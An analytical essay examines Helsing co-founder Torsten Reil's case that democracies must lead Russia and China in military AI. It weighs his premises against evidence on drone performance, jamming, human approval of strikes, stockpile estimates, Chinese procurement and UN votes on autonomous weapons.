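# Torsten Reil on the military AI race between democracies and autocracies

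## Who is Torsten Reil, and which states does he think democracies are competing with?

Torsten Reil is a co-founder and co-chief executive of Helsing, a Munich company that builds artificial intelligence for weapons and sells only to countries it judges to be democratic. He thinks democracies are competing over military AI with authoritarian states, above all Russia and China. He argues that they will lose if they hold back by not funding the technology, refusing to work on it or limiting what weapons may decide by themselves. He has made this case piecemeal in interviews, conference talks and press briefings, often alongside colleagues whose views are similar but not identical to his.

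Reil studied computational biology at the University of Oxford, and his first company, NaturalMotion, grew out of the university. The company simulated creatures whose bodies obeyed physics and whose movements came from neural networks. Film studios used the technology in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the games studio Rockstar used it in *Grand Theft Auto*. NaturalMotion later began making its own phone games, and the American games company Zynga bought it. In March 2021 Reil founded Helsing with Gundbert Scherf, a former McKinsey partner who had worked in the German defence ministry, and Niklas Köhler, a machine-learning engineer.

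Much of what Reil has said about his motives comes from one long podcast interview in December 2024, 20VC's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024). Recall's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024) is a machine-generated summary of that interview, useful for the gist of his answers but not for his exact words.

### Helsing's products and money

Helsing began by making software for other firms' machines. For example, it works with the Swedish manufacturer Saab on an upgrade to the Eurofighter's electronic-warfare equipment. In December 2024 it announced a drone of its own, the HX-2, which carries up to five kilograms of explosive and has a range of about 100 kilometres. Reil told 20VC that Helsing wanted cheap, accurate drones in very large numbers but found no Western manufacturer able to supply them, so it decided to build a simple airframe and put the complexity into the software. In early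 2025 Helsing agreed to supply Ukraine with 6,000 HX-2s, in addition to 4,000 HF-1s, an earlier drone with a plywood body, that Germany was paying for.

Helsing has since added an underwater glider that listens for ships and submarines, and it is developing a pilotless combat jet, the CA-1 Europa. The jet had not yet flown in July 2026, according to the defence newsletter Großwald, and Helsing plans a first flight for 2027. In November 2026 the company launched Clarity, a competitor to Maven, the military intelligence software made by the American firm Palantir.

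Helsing had about 350 staff at the time of the 20VC interview and 600 by July 2025. By February 2026 it had more than 1,000, according to a staff biography, CDA Institute's *Dr Benjamin Tallis* (2026). Its funding has grown faster. On 13 July 2026 Helsing (2026) announced that it had raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion. No German company had ever raised so much in a single round, according to *German Defense Start-Up Sets New VC Record* (2026), a notice from GTAI, Germany's trade and investment agency. The investors listed in Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion* are American venture firms and banks and a Canadian pension fund, though Helsing says it is still predominantly European-owned.

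Nobody outside Helsing knows whether it makes a profit. Lunden (2026), in *Helsing is now Europe’s biggest defence tech startup*, noted that the company had disclosed no financial results. She also reported a framework agreement under which Germany may buy strike drones and other systems from Helsing and its rival Stark for as much as €4.3 billion. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported allegations that Helsing's drones were overpriced and its software was glitchy. Former employees were among those who raised concerns.

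So Reil sells what he says democracies must buy. That is a reason to check his premises, and no reason to think them false. He does not always talk the market up, either. At a London conference in October 2025 he said that European defence start-ups were in a bubble and that "80% of these companies probably won't make it", as Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025) recorded. (It is, admittedly, a comfortable thing for the largest of them to say.)

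### Drones, jamming and the human in the loop

A strike drone is a single-use drone that carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target. It is also called a loitering munition, because it can circle until a target appears. Most strike drones depend on a radio link to an operator and on satellite navigation, and an enemy can jam, or block, both signals. Reil told 20VC that there is a jamming station every few kilometres along the Ukrainian front. Drones can get around jamming by handling more of their navigation and control on board. The HX-2, for example, navigates with AI and stored map data instead of satellites.

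Once a drone can navigate and recognise a target unaided, its makers have to decide how much more it should do on its own. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack before it happens, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

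Helsing requires a person to approve each attack by its HX-2 drone. Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025) reports that Simon Brunjes, who runs Helsing's land business, explained the procedure at the company's first press day in July 2025. If the drone loses contact, it aborts the attack and flies back to the last point where it had a connection, and a person decides again. Brunjes added that Helsing could technically remove the human but had chosen not to on moral grounds. Company policy, which Helsing could change, is therefore the main thing keeping the HX-2 from being an autonomous weapon.

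A person's approval is not always much of a check, either. *Dedication To Mission*, Helsing's statement of principles, acknowledges that how well people scrutinise an AI depends on their mental load, how tired they are, how reliable they believe the system to be and how its screens present the choice. Reil expects one operator to control several drones at once, which would add to the mental load.

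### Crimea and the two predicted invasions

Reil traces his concern to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula in the Black Sea. According to Recall, he was alarmed that European and other Western governments penalised Russia very little, even though it had territorial ambitions. From then on, he felt that another attempt was only a matter of time. He thinks democratic societies did not follow the thought through because they disliked the conclusion that they would have to spend money on defence and think about war again.

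When the founders set up Helsing in March 2021, they expected Russia to invade Ukraine and China to invade Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. They thought these shocks would rouse the democracies. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, sooner than they had expected.

Reil was telling this story in December 2024, and a remembered forecast deserves less credit than one written down at the time. In Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe*, Scherf similarly says the founders were already convinced when they met in 2020 that "Europe's democracies are under attack", but he is hardly an independent witness. Reil's regret about Helsing's early priorities is better evidence. He told 20VC that if he had known how soon the war would come, Helsing would have concentrated from the beginning on electronic warfare, navigation without GPS and resistance to jamming. People who invent their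 foresight afterwards do not usually volunteer that they had the wrong priorities. The founders seem to have correctly anticipated the direction of events, with only a vague idea of the timing.

Crimea supports only part of Reil's argument, however. It is evidence that an authoritarian state will attack when it expects to get away with it. The failure he describes in 2014 was one of political will, which better software would not have fixed. His case for a race in military AI also depends on the belief that autonomy and software were about to change defence in a way no one could stop, and the annexation is not evidence for that. Reil says the founders held this belief too in 2021.

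### Russia nearby, China at a distance

Reil sees Russia as the near threat. In the 20VC interview he said a threat to NATO's eastern flank, the members closest to Russia, was plausible, and that Britain and Germany could learn from the Scandinavian and Baltic countries, which take it more seriously. At the press day he said that Russia builds or refurbishes about 1,500 tanks a year and puts most of them into storage, and that one has to assume Putin means to use them "somehow, and probably not in Ukraine".

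Reil is inferring an intention from a stockpile, which could have other explanations. An army that has lost many tanks may simply be refilling its reserves. His word "assume" suggests that he was offering a basis for planning and did not claim to know of any decision in Moscow. Resilience Media's *Helsing CEO Torsten Reil Urges Europe to Build for Defence Tech Sovereignty* (2025) reports that he later pointed to incursions into Polish and Estonian airspace, in a conference discussion in October 2025. These incursions are stronger evidence than a stockpile because they are actions, though probing a neighbour's air defences is still far from invading it.

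Helsing's team told the journalists at its press day that in a full-scale war with Russia the German army would use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day. At that rate, it would need 120,000 for the 60 days the team allows for factories to speed up production. The team also expects Russia to know where many of the stores are and to destroy 40 to 50 per cent of the stock in the first hours, so it estimates that the army would need nearly 200,000. That figure assumes a 40 per cent loss; with a 50 per cent loss, the army would need 240,000. Helsing makes the drones, and the journalists did not learn who had supplied the starting figure of 2,000 a day.

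Reil has said far less about China. His fullest remarks are a few sentences near the end of the 20VC interview. He said that no one can predict what will happen over Taiwan, but that a conflict is plausible and could come sooner rather than later. China has openly stated its goal of reunification, he said, and people should take it at its word. He thinks people avoid the subject because it is unpleasant. The only other notable mention of China in the interview came in a round of quick questions, when Reil was asked which company he would like to work at for a day. He chose ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so that he could shut down the app, which he regards as addictive and a possible tool of manipulation.

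People around Reil talk about China, so it is easy to attribute their views to him. At the press day, Brunjes raised the prospect of a full-scale war "with Russia or China". At the October 2025 conference, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, an investor who sits on Helsing's board, called Europe's dependence on China for drone manufacturing a critical problem. The 2026 coverage does not show Reil discussing China himself. When Lunden reported the July funding round, she quoted his earlier remarks about Poland and Estonia. An interview with Scherf from early in the year, osna.fm's *Kamikaze Drone Maker Helsing Calls for Europe to Arm NATO's Eastern Flank*, was again about Russia's neighbours.

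When Reil discusses China, he talks about its intentions towards Taiwan. He has not explained how a Chinese lead in military AI would endanger Europe, or what Helsing's drones would contribute to a war in the Pacific. He mentions Iran mainly as the source of a drone design that Russia now manufactures. As he describes it, the contest between democracies and autocracies is mostly a plan for deterring Russia.

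### Selling only to democracies

Helsing also applies the division to its customers, and has pledged to sell only to democratic governments. Reil told 20VC that it starts with the Democracy Index, which the research arm of the Economist Group publishes each year. Analysts score countries from 0 to 10 on such things as elections, civil liberties and the working of government, then class them as full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes or authoritarian regimes. Reil said the answer is clear for countries near the top or the bottom. For those in the middle, Helsing decides case by case, considering whether the government has recently changed, whether the country belongs to alliances of democracies and how a sale would affect democracies elsewhere.

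Many countries fall in the middle. The index has long classed Ukraine, where Helsing's drones are in use, as a hybrid regime, and it puts Turkey, a NATO member, in the same class. A company that sold by score alone would have to refuse both. The further considerations can justify selling to Ukraine, whose defence matters to every democracy to its west, but applying them takes judgement, and honest people could disagree about Turkey.

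Staff take part in that judgement through regular ethics workshops, where they debate particular cases, if possible before a real one arises. Software for strike drones was one of the harder cases. Reil says he wants everyone to understand a decision, including those who disagree with it. He has also said that Helsing's founders lead and set the direction, so they appear to make the final decision. Helsing promises a "transparent and standardised" process, but its public statement gives no cut-off score and names no country it has turned down, so an outsider cannot tell how strict the rule is.

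Reil thinks a defence company has to go beyond export law, because the law is static. He said this when the conversation had turned to Israel and the swing in world opinion after the events in Gaza. He seems to mean that a country can change faster than the rules on selling to it, and that a firm which waits for the rules to change will arm governments it should not. This is his reply to the obvious objection that a company's founders shouldn't decide who counts as a democracy, since arms exports already need permission from governments, which answer to voters.

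This answer is good but incomplete. Helsing cannot sell where the law forbids it, so its own rule can only shorten the list of buyers, and a company that declines business takes away nobody's authority. But in the same statement of principles, Helsing argues that we should "give sovereign democracies control over the ethical decisions" about weapons, and it is awkward for a company to hold that view while deciding for itself which states qualify. The rule also applies only when Helsing chooses a customer, so a country that bought drones as a democracy will still have them if its next government is not democratic.

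## Why does Reil think democracies will lose if they hold back?

Reil expects authoritarian states to fight with large numbers of autonomous weapons. He thinks older arms cannot stop such weapons, and that a country which starts late cannot learn to build them in time. He has made the case in scattered remarks, which fit together as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Authoritarian states will field autonomous weapons in large numbers, as Reil told 20VC in December 2024.
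2. Those states probably will not share democracies' red lines, he said in the same interview. A red line is a limit that a state or company sets on what its weapons may do, whatever the military advantage.
3. Tanks and artillery cannot cope with such weapons, he also told 20VC.
4. A country that waits "five to seven years" will be unable to catch up. Reil said this at Helsing's press day in July 2025, according to Resilience Media.
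5. Democracies therefore need a technological lead in order to keep their red lines. Reil drew this conclusion in the 20VC interview.

Reil's conclusion is milder than the four premises might suggest. He seems to think that a side with better weapons can win without using them in every way it could. Someone else who accepted the same premises could argue that democracies should drop their limits and fight as their enemies do.

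Premises 1 and 2 are forecasts that depend on what Russia and China build and permit. Helsing has said much more about premises 3 and 4, which concern weapons and engineering.

### How cheap drones could beat expensive armies

Reil told 20VC that defence is having its "Tesla moment". Tesla designed its cars around software while older carmakers were still refining engines. At the press day, he and Scherf said that arms makers have traditionally built very complex machines and added some software to support them. Helsing wants a simple machine to carry sensors and software that do the difficult work.

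The software matters mainly because of jamming. Once an enemy blocks the radio link, the pilot of an ordinary strike drone can no longer see through its camera or steer it, so even thousands of these drones can be useless near a good jammer.

The HX-2 does more of this work on board. It compares the view from a downward-facing camera with its stored map. Its software picks out possible targets, and Brunjes told Ukrinform that it can find the same target again with 99.9 per cent accuracy. A person then approves the attack, after which the drone tracks the target by itself and can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the link.

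When Helsing (2024) announced the HX-2 drone, it promised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance". Soldiers at the front are more cautious. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a reporter watched a Ukrainian crew try the drone near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. The motor failed at the first attempt, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. Then clouds came over, the pilot struggled to navigate and the crew gave up. On a later flight, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. Their commander said that the HX-2 was fast and hard to shoot down, but vulnerable to electronic warfare, as most drones are. He added that its AI could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed.

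A few flights by one crew prove little, and Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for anyone to judge their performance. Its earlier drone, the HF-1, also began badly. A sergeant in the same unit said Helsing had improved it in response to complaints and it now hit more than half its targets in the area. On-board AI evidently helps against jamming, but jamming is still a problem.

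The last part of the mechanism is precise mass, meaning large numbers of cheap weapons that are each accurate enough to hit a chosen target. Helsing's workers can assemble the core frame of a drone in about 45 minutes, before adding motors and electronics, and its Altra software lets one operator control a swarm. Enough drones arriving together can saturate a defence by using up its ammunition. Suppose a defender has 40 interceptor missiles, each of which brings down its target nine times in ten. If 30 drones attack, about three get through. If 200 attack, about 164 get through, because the defender runs out of missiles after 40 shots. If each missile costs more than the drone it destroys, even a hit costs the defender more than the attacker. Saturation favours the attacker only until the defender finds an equally cheap defence, such as guns or small interceptor drones.

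Scherf's favourite example is Ukraine, which he says crippled half of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without a navy of its own. Ukraine did much of this with missiles and remotely steered boats, so the example is better evidence for cheap weapons than for autonomous ones.

Reil's claim about tanks and artillery is too strong. Helsing itself called the HX-2 "a powerful complement to artillery systems", which implies that artillery is still useful. Ukraine asked the company for drones with a range of 40 to 100 kilometres because ordinary guns could not reach that far. And Reil's best-known evidence of Russian intentions is a growing store of tanks, which would pose little threat if tanks no longer worked. He could reasonably answer that tanks are still dangerous to a country without drones, but that would reduce his claim to the more modest one that tanks and artillery are no longer enough by themselves.

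### How many drones would an army need?

Helsing estimates that the German army would need nearly 200,000 drones in store. It divides the 120,000 drones that the army would use in 60 days by 0.6, the share of the stock that would survive if Russia destroyed 40 per cent in the first attack.

The result depends heavily on assumptions about how well the army hides its stores and how quickly factories can meet wartime demand. If the army hid its stores so well that Russia destroyed only 10 per cent, about 133,000 drones would be enough. If factories could meet wartime demand after 30 days instead of 60, the army would need 100,000, even with the 40 per cent loss.

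When Helsing gave these figures, its German factory was making just over 450 HX-2s a month and had room to reach 1,000, Ukrinform reported. At 1,000 a month, the factory would take almost 17 years to build a stock of 200,000. In wartime the army would use 60,000 a month, 60 times the factory's full capacity. Other manufacturers would share the work, and Helsing intends to expand, but the gap shows why its founders talk so much about simple hardware.

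Storing so many drones is also a problem because they go out of date. Brunjes said that conditions on the Ukrainian battlefield change about every two weeks, largely because each side keeps adjusting its jamming. A drone stored for two years would need new software at the least, and possibly a new radio. This favours drones that engineers can update easily, as Helsing says its own are, and paying for factories that can expand quickly rather than filling warehouses now.

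### Can a latecomer catch up?

Reil told the journalists in Munich that building the right teams in Europe now costs "a couple of billion". He said that anyone who sits out the next five to seven years "will be so far off you simply cannot catch up anymore".

Köhler, Helsing's third founder, gave the fullest explanation. He said that leading AI research needs so much money and computing power that only private companies can now afford it, and that European governments spread their funds too thinly because each country wants its own champion. The team added that traditional arms makers spend around 3 per cent on research and development while they wait for government contracts, whereas companies with venture capital spend 30 to 40 per cent without waiting for them.

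Köhler illustrated what happens to those who fall behind by describing small European firms that look competitive for a couple of years until an American company with 10, 100 or 1,000 times the resources "annihilates" them. The danger in this example is commercial and doesn't involve Russia or China. A Europe that lost this contest could still buy good American drones, as long as the United States was willing to sell them. But it would lose sovereignty, which Reil uses to mean Europe's ability to build and control its own defence technology without depending on others. He may be right to want that, but it is a different goal from keeping ahead of the autocracies.

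Helsing's own history also counts against the claim that latecomers cannot catch up. The company was founded in 2021 and announced its own strike drone less than four years later. It hired its chief scientist, Antoine Bordes, from Meta, where he had led an AI laboratory, so a newcomer with money can evidently recruit some of the knowledge it lacks. Helsing's AI fighter pilot, Centaur, trains against copies of itself and can gather a million simulated flight hours in 72 hours. A rival with enough computers could do something similar, but it would need longer to gain combat experience and build working factories.

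Reil doesn't need such a strong claim, though. The danger of a temporary gap is enough to justify starting early, because a country that is attacked while it is three years behind has to fight with what it has, even if it would have caught up later.

### Which kind of holding back does the argument rule out?

The argument is strongest against refusing to fund military AI. If rivals are going to field large numbers of autonomous weapons, and factories and engineering teams take years to build, a government that spends nothing is taking a serious risk. This doesn't determine what the government should buy, and some of the money might do more good if spent on defences against drones. European governments have also largely stopped holding back on funding. Germany, for example, plans to raise its defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2029.

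Reil's argument is weaker against people who refuse to work on the technology. If nearly every engineer and investor in Europe refused, Helsing could not exist, and for a time the investors came close. Resilience Media reported that Reil told the October 2025 conference that European venture funds "didn't want to touch defence" when Helsing started, but that almost all of them now want to invest. But since the danger arises only if almost everyone refuses, an individual engineer can accept all of Reil's premises without being obliged to take part.

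Reil's premises give the least support to removing limits on what weapons may decide by themselves, and he concludes that democracies should be able to keep such limits. Jamming is a reason to let a drone fly and steer without a link, but not in itself a reason to let it choose whom to attack. Only the premise about red lines bears directly on these limits, and it could support either side, because keeping a limit is a greater disadvantage when the enemy ignores it.

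Scherf is blunter about restraint than Reil. According to Ukrinform, he complained at the press day that Europeans always discuss military AI in terms of risks and dangers, and said that restraint without the ability to act is "nothing more than weakness". He has a point about countries without autonomous weapons, because a country can't show restraint with weapons it doesn't have. But his remark doesn't apply to a country that builds them and then decides to limit them.

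### Would a person still approve each attack?

Helsing's rule that a person must approve each attack makes its drones less effective militarily. The HX-2 must stay linked to its operator until the operator approves the target, and it turns back if jamming cuts the link before then. An enemy with good jammers can therefore still prevent the attack, and Helsing could remove that weakness by letting the drone decide whether to attack. The weakness matters most where jamming is heaviest, which is where Helsing says its drones are most needed.

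Trade publications have described the arrangement in different ways. Janes, the defence publisher, took Helsing's claims in December 2024 to mean that the HX-2 could search for, identify and attack targets after losing contact with its operator. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports that the company considers it a human-on-the-loop weapon. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* describes the human as in the loop. The same drone could fit any of these descriptions, depending on how Helsing sets its software.

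Brunjes told Ukrinform only that Helsing was not letting the drone choose and strike targets on its own for Ukrainian forces "at this time". He had seen targets near the front that were close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and he wanted a person to decide in such places.

He then said a full-scale war with Russia or China would be different. Resilience Media paraphrased him as saying that democracies risk losing such a war if they cannot match an enemy who does not care about these moral concerns. In its account, he thinks democracies should be aware of the ethical questions but must not lose a war because of them.

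This is hard to reconcile with his reason for the rule. A Russian attack on NATO would probably begin in countries such as Estonia or Poland, which also have kindergartens. Children there would face much the same danger as in Ukraine, and the only difference would be that protecting them required a greater sacrifice.

Brunjes was speaking for himself, or at most for Helsing, but Reil has moved partly towards the same position. In an interview at the Bloomberg technology summit in London in October 2025, he accepted a human on the loop for drones used in large numbers. Helsing has already tested a similar arrangement in flight over the Baltic Sea, where Centaur made all the decisions about manoeuvring and engaging a target while the human pilot sat in the cockpit without intervening.

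An army using 2,000 drones a day could still have a person approve each one, since 100 operators would have only 20 decisions each. Individual approval becomes difficult when many drones arrive at once, as they must to saturate a defence. If 200 drones reach their targets within five minutes and ten operators share them, each operator has 15 seconds per decision. Helsing's commercial aims add to the pressure. Scherf told an arms fair in September 2025 that he wanted "less operators and more drones", Janes reported.

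A human on the loop is also a poor answer to jamming, because the person needs a link to see what the drone is doing and stop it, and jamming cuts that link. In a heavily jammed war, the choice is between having a person approve the target while the link still works and letting the drone choose its own.

Reil's argument can therefore undermine the limits it is meant to protect. He wants democracies to have a technological lead so that they can keep their red lines despite the military disadvantage these create. But if the lead shrinks or the disadvantage grows, the same reasoning becomes a reason to give up the limits, and limits that can be given up in this way are not red lines. In Reil's defence, a country close to defeat would probably abandon its limits faster than one with a comfortable lead. The lead may well be the best protection available, but it does not guarantee that the limits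 will hold, and Helsing's published ethics statement contains no limit on autonomy that the company promises to keep in every war.

Germany, one of Helsing's main customers, has already loosened its position. In 2020 its government told parliament that a human must decide on, control and take responsibility for the use of a weapon. Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen*, for the investigative newsroom Correctiv, that the armed forces' new AI policy distinguishes human control from human interaction. As an example, the defence ministry told him that a ship's defences, once a person has authorised it, might fight off incoming missiles, drones and attack boats by themselves. In its second example, a weapon might keep firing at enemy positions without further human action to help rescue isolated soldiers. This is more troubling because people are likely to be in those positions. The ministry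 maintains that humans still decide whether to use force, but it would not say which steps of an attack a person must carry out. Nothing suggests that Reil's argument caused the change, but the change does show that a democracy's limits can move within six years.

States have failed to agree on either an international ban on fully autonomous weapons or a convention on AI in weapons, as Marxsen (2026) points out in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*. They argue instead about "meaningful human control", a phrase that he thinks still needs a more precise definition. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, lists several criteria for it, including whether the person understands the system, can predict what it will do, and can monitor it and intervene effectively. A drone that chose its own target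 after losing its link would not meet the criterion of effective intervention, however well its operator understood it.

Helsing replies that only those who build the technology can set its limits. If open societies care about ethics, Helsing writes, "we cannot leave the development of advanced defence technologies to third parties". Reil made a similar point at the October 2025 conference, where he said that Europe must be able to control how much autonomy it is prepared to accept.

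This argument has some merit. Software settings determine what a drone does when it loses its link, and a country that buys a closed foreign system has to trust the manufacturer about them. But buyers also have some power, since they can refuse a weapon that attacks without approval or require approval in the contract. And a manufacturer that can set a limit may not be willing to keep it. The best evidence that Helsing is willing would be a limit it had kept despite a real military disadvantage. The closest example is its drones in Ukraine, which turn back when they lose contact, but Brunjes has already said that a larger war would reopen the question.

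## Are Russia and China ahead, and do they accept fewer limits?

China leads the world in making drones, and Russia launches them in very large numbers, but neither has shown a lead in weapons that choose their own targets. Russia fits Reil's description of a country that accepts fewer limits well. China is harder to classify, and the United States now votes with Russia on autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

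### Autonomy in Russian drones

Russia fired more than 50,000 Shahed drones at Ukraine in 2025, or about 137 a day, according to *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and for Airbus's defence arm, wrote it as a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. The Shahed is a long-range strike drone of Iranian design. The basic version flies to coordinates entered before launch, so it needs little AI to hit a fixed target such as a power station.

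Autonomy helps more against vehicles and other things that move. The most useful kind in Ukraine so far is terminal guidance, in which a person picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. The HX-2 also uses it. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, said that average Ukrainian pilots hit perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the time when they steer by hand, and elite ones up to 75 per cent. With terminal guidance, he said, the rate is above 80 per cent after about half an hour's training. At those rates, an average pilot would need 12 or 13 drones to hit ten targets, instead of 50 to 67. Joshi seems to have got the 80 per cent figure from the companies that build these systems, so it may be too high.

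Those results are Ukrainian. In the same interview Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military capabilities in the Biden administration, asked listeners to imagine Russia's Shaheds with similar guidance, so he evidently did not think Shaheds had it as standard. The operator of a Lancet, Russia's best-known short-range strike drone, usually picks the target through the drone's camera.

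Russia is trying to make its drones more autonomous. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a newer strike drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. That would make it an autonomous weapon. Ukraine has an interest in what it says about Russian weapons, but its engineers also have wreckage to examine. They can identify a drone's processor from the wreckage much more easily than they can tell how well its software works. Reil's forecast that Russia will field autonomous weapons in large numbers is plausible, though most of the drones it has launched in large numbers so far are not autonomous.

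### What a parade or a tender can show about China

In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and pilotless jets designed to fly beside piloted ones. The parade is evidence that China has built at least one of each and wants foreigners to see them, but it doesn't show how many more exist or whether their software works.

Procurement documents are better evidence, because an army has less reason to show off in them. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read thousands of public procurement requests that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), issued over three years. They report in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) that the PLA is working on AI to pilot combat vehicles, to find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space, and to coordinate swarms of drones. It also wants small, cheap drones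 in large quantities. Many of the requests set short deadlines, which suggests the PLA is testing what existing technology can do instead of waiting for a breakthrough.

However, a request shows only what the PLA wants, and a supplier may never deliver it. Public requests also leave out whatever the PLA buys in secret, so they could understate its progress as well as overstate it. The researchers write that the PLA "is delivering", but their example is swarms that it is still developing. They also write that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks data that nobody can collect from the internet, such as the electromagnetic signatures of foreign radars. It would also have to train operators quickly and stop its drones from destroying one another. Even though their essay urges Washington to hurry, the researchers do not put China ahead. They credit the United States with better computing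 power, talent and operational experience, and expect China to keep the gap narrow.

They also expect technological advantages to be "hard won but ultimately short-lived", because defence technology changes so fast. If they are right, a democracy that falls behind has a better chance of recovering than Reil suggests when he warns that latecomers can never catch up.

### Models, factories and armies

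A country can be ahead in AI models, in factories or in what its army uses, and no country is clearly ahead in all three.

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. Urbanski overstates China's progress when he writes, citing Stanford University's AI Index, that the American lead has "evaporated". The leading Chinese models are, as he says, open-weight, so anyone can download, run and alter them, including Russia or a European company. But a gap of a few months between large general-purpose models probably matters little for strike drones, which need compact software that can recognise a vehicle. Horowitz says it is not yet clear how closely military gains track advances in AI. Europe has no lead in large models, and Urbanski does not expect it to produce world-class ones in the foreseeable future.

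China's lead in manufacturing is much clearer. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany. It also makes 90 to 98 per cent of the permanent magnets that drone motors need, and Urbanski's commentary lists Helsing among the companies whose magnets Beijing could withhold. This dependence is a serious problem for Reil's idea of sovereignty, and better software would not solve it. Urbanski also repeats an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year. That estimate is more doubtful, because it would require about 2.7 million drones a day, each with explosives, and nobody has tried it.

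Large numbers of cheap drones can do damage even if their software is ordinary. Urbanski writes that in the war with Iran, drones costing a few thousand dollars each drew interceptors costing millions, and the United States used up about half its stock of Patriot missiles. Replacing them will take four to five years.

How well armies use the technology is the hardest thing to measure and may matter most. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that countries are competing over adoption more than spending. An army gains little from money or research if it cannot turn them into equipment and habits that its soldiers use. Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but their government will be slow to adopt them, while China may make them later but adopt them faster.

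The Pentagon's purchases give Reil some reason to worry. By mid-2026 it had ordered 22,320 systems under its drone initiative and received fewer than 3,000 of them, according to Urbanski. Ukraine built around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025. The two totals cover different machines, but money can hardly explain the difference, since Ukraine's economy is far smaller. China, by contrast, has plenty of factories but has not been tested in a recent war. Urbanski makes the sensible guess that it could obtain battlefield data from Russia, which needs Chinese components.

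### Reil's prediction that Europe will lead

In October 2025 Reil predicted that Europe would lead even the United States in deploying AI-enabled autonomous systems. Three months earlier he had warned that anyone who waited could never catch up. The two statements are compatible if the warning was conditional, and Reil may think European governments heeded it, since they have begun to spend. He was also comparing Europe with the United States, so his prediction could come true even if China out-produced both. The Pentagon's deliveries are not especially hard to exceed, and Europe may already lead the United States if Ukraine counts as part of Europe.

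The prediction fits less well with the urgency of his case. If Europe is about to overtake the country with the best AI, a European government might reasonably ask why it cannot keep a few limits on its weapons. Reil also did not expect most of Europe's start-ups to share in the success. Bloomberg reported that he warned of a bubble that same month and said, "There will be consolidation."

Helsing's own record does not settle the matter. The best public evidence on the HX-2 in combat is still the handful of troubled flights that DW watched near Pokrovsk. Helsing's reply, that too few had flown for anyone to judge them, was fair, but it was also an admission. An army has not adopted a weapon that it has barely flown. The older HF-1 does better. Its hit rate of more than half, by the sergeant's account, beats the average hand-steered drone in Joshi's figures and falls short of the best guided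 ones. (The targets and distances may have differed a good deal.)

Germany's framework agreement with Helsing and Stark is evidence of what Germany expects from the two companies, but little evidence of how well their drones perform. The €4.3 billion is a ceiling, so Germany can still order less if the drones perform poorly.

### How states vote on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on a resolution about autonomous weapons. Voting in favour commits a country to very little. In 2025, for example, the Assembly asked the parties to an existing weapons convention to finish a draft of possible rules "with a view to future negotiations". The votes against are therefore more revealing than the votes in favour.

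The Assembly approved the 2024 resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records.

| Country | December 2024 | December 2025 |
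|---|---|---|
| Russia | No | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States | Yes | No |
| Israel | Abstained | No |
| Germany | Yes | Yes or did not vote |
| Ukraine | Abstained | Yes or did not vote |
| Poland | Abstained | Abstained |

Each side of the split includes both democracies and autocracies. India, a democracy, opposed the first resolution along with Russia and Belarus, while China and Israel abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela among the 2025 co-sponsors, along with Austria, Ireland and Switzerland. Cuba gives up little by supporting limits, since it is unlikely to build such weapons.

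Fear of Russia explains some of the abstentions better than form of government does. In 2024 Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained, presumably because they did not want to rule out weapons they might need. But Finland and Norway border Russia, and both voted yes.

The American reversal is the most awkward for Reil. The United States also switched from yes to no on a broader resolution about military AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes its delegation objecting to a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". In a separate vote in 2025, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. Nine countries voted against it, including France, Britain, Russia, the United States and North Korea, but not China. They may have disliked other parts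 of the text, so their votes don't show that they would let a machine launch a missile.

### The Geneva talks of 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties, including Russia, China and the United States, and decides by consensus. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Russia, China and the United States could therefore agree at least on the definition.

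States disagreed on whether to adopt binding rules. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rules and 130 that favoured a legally binding instrument. Support was lower among the 26 states that spoke most at the March 2026 session, where 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

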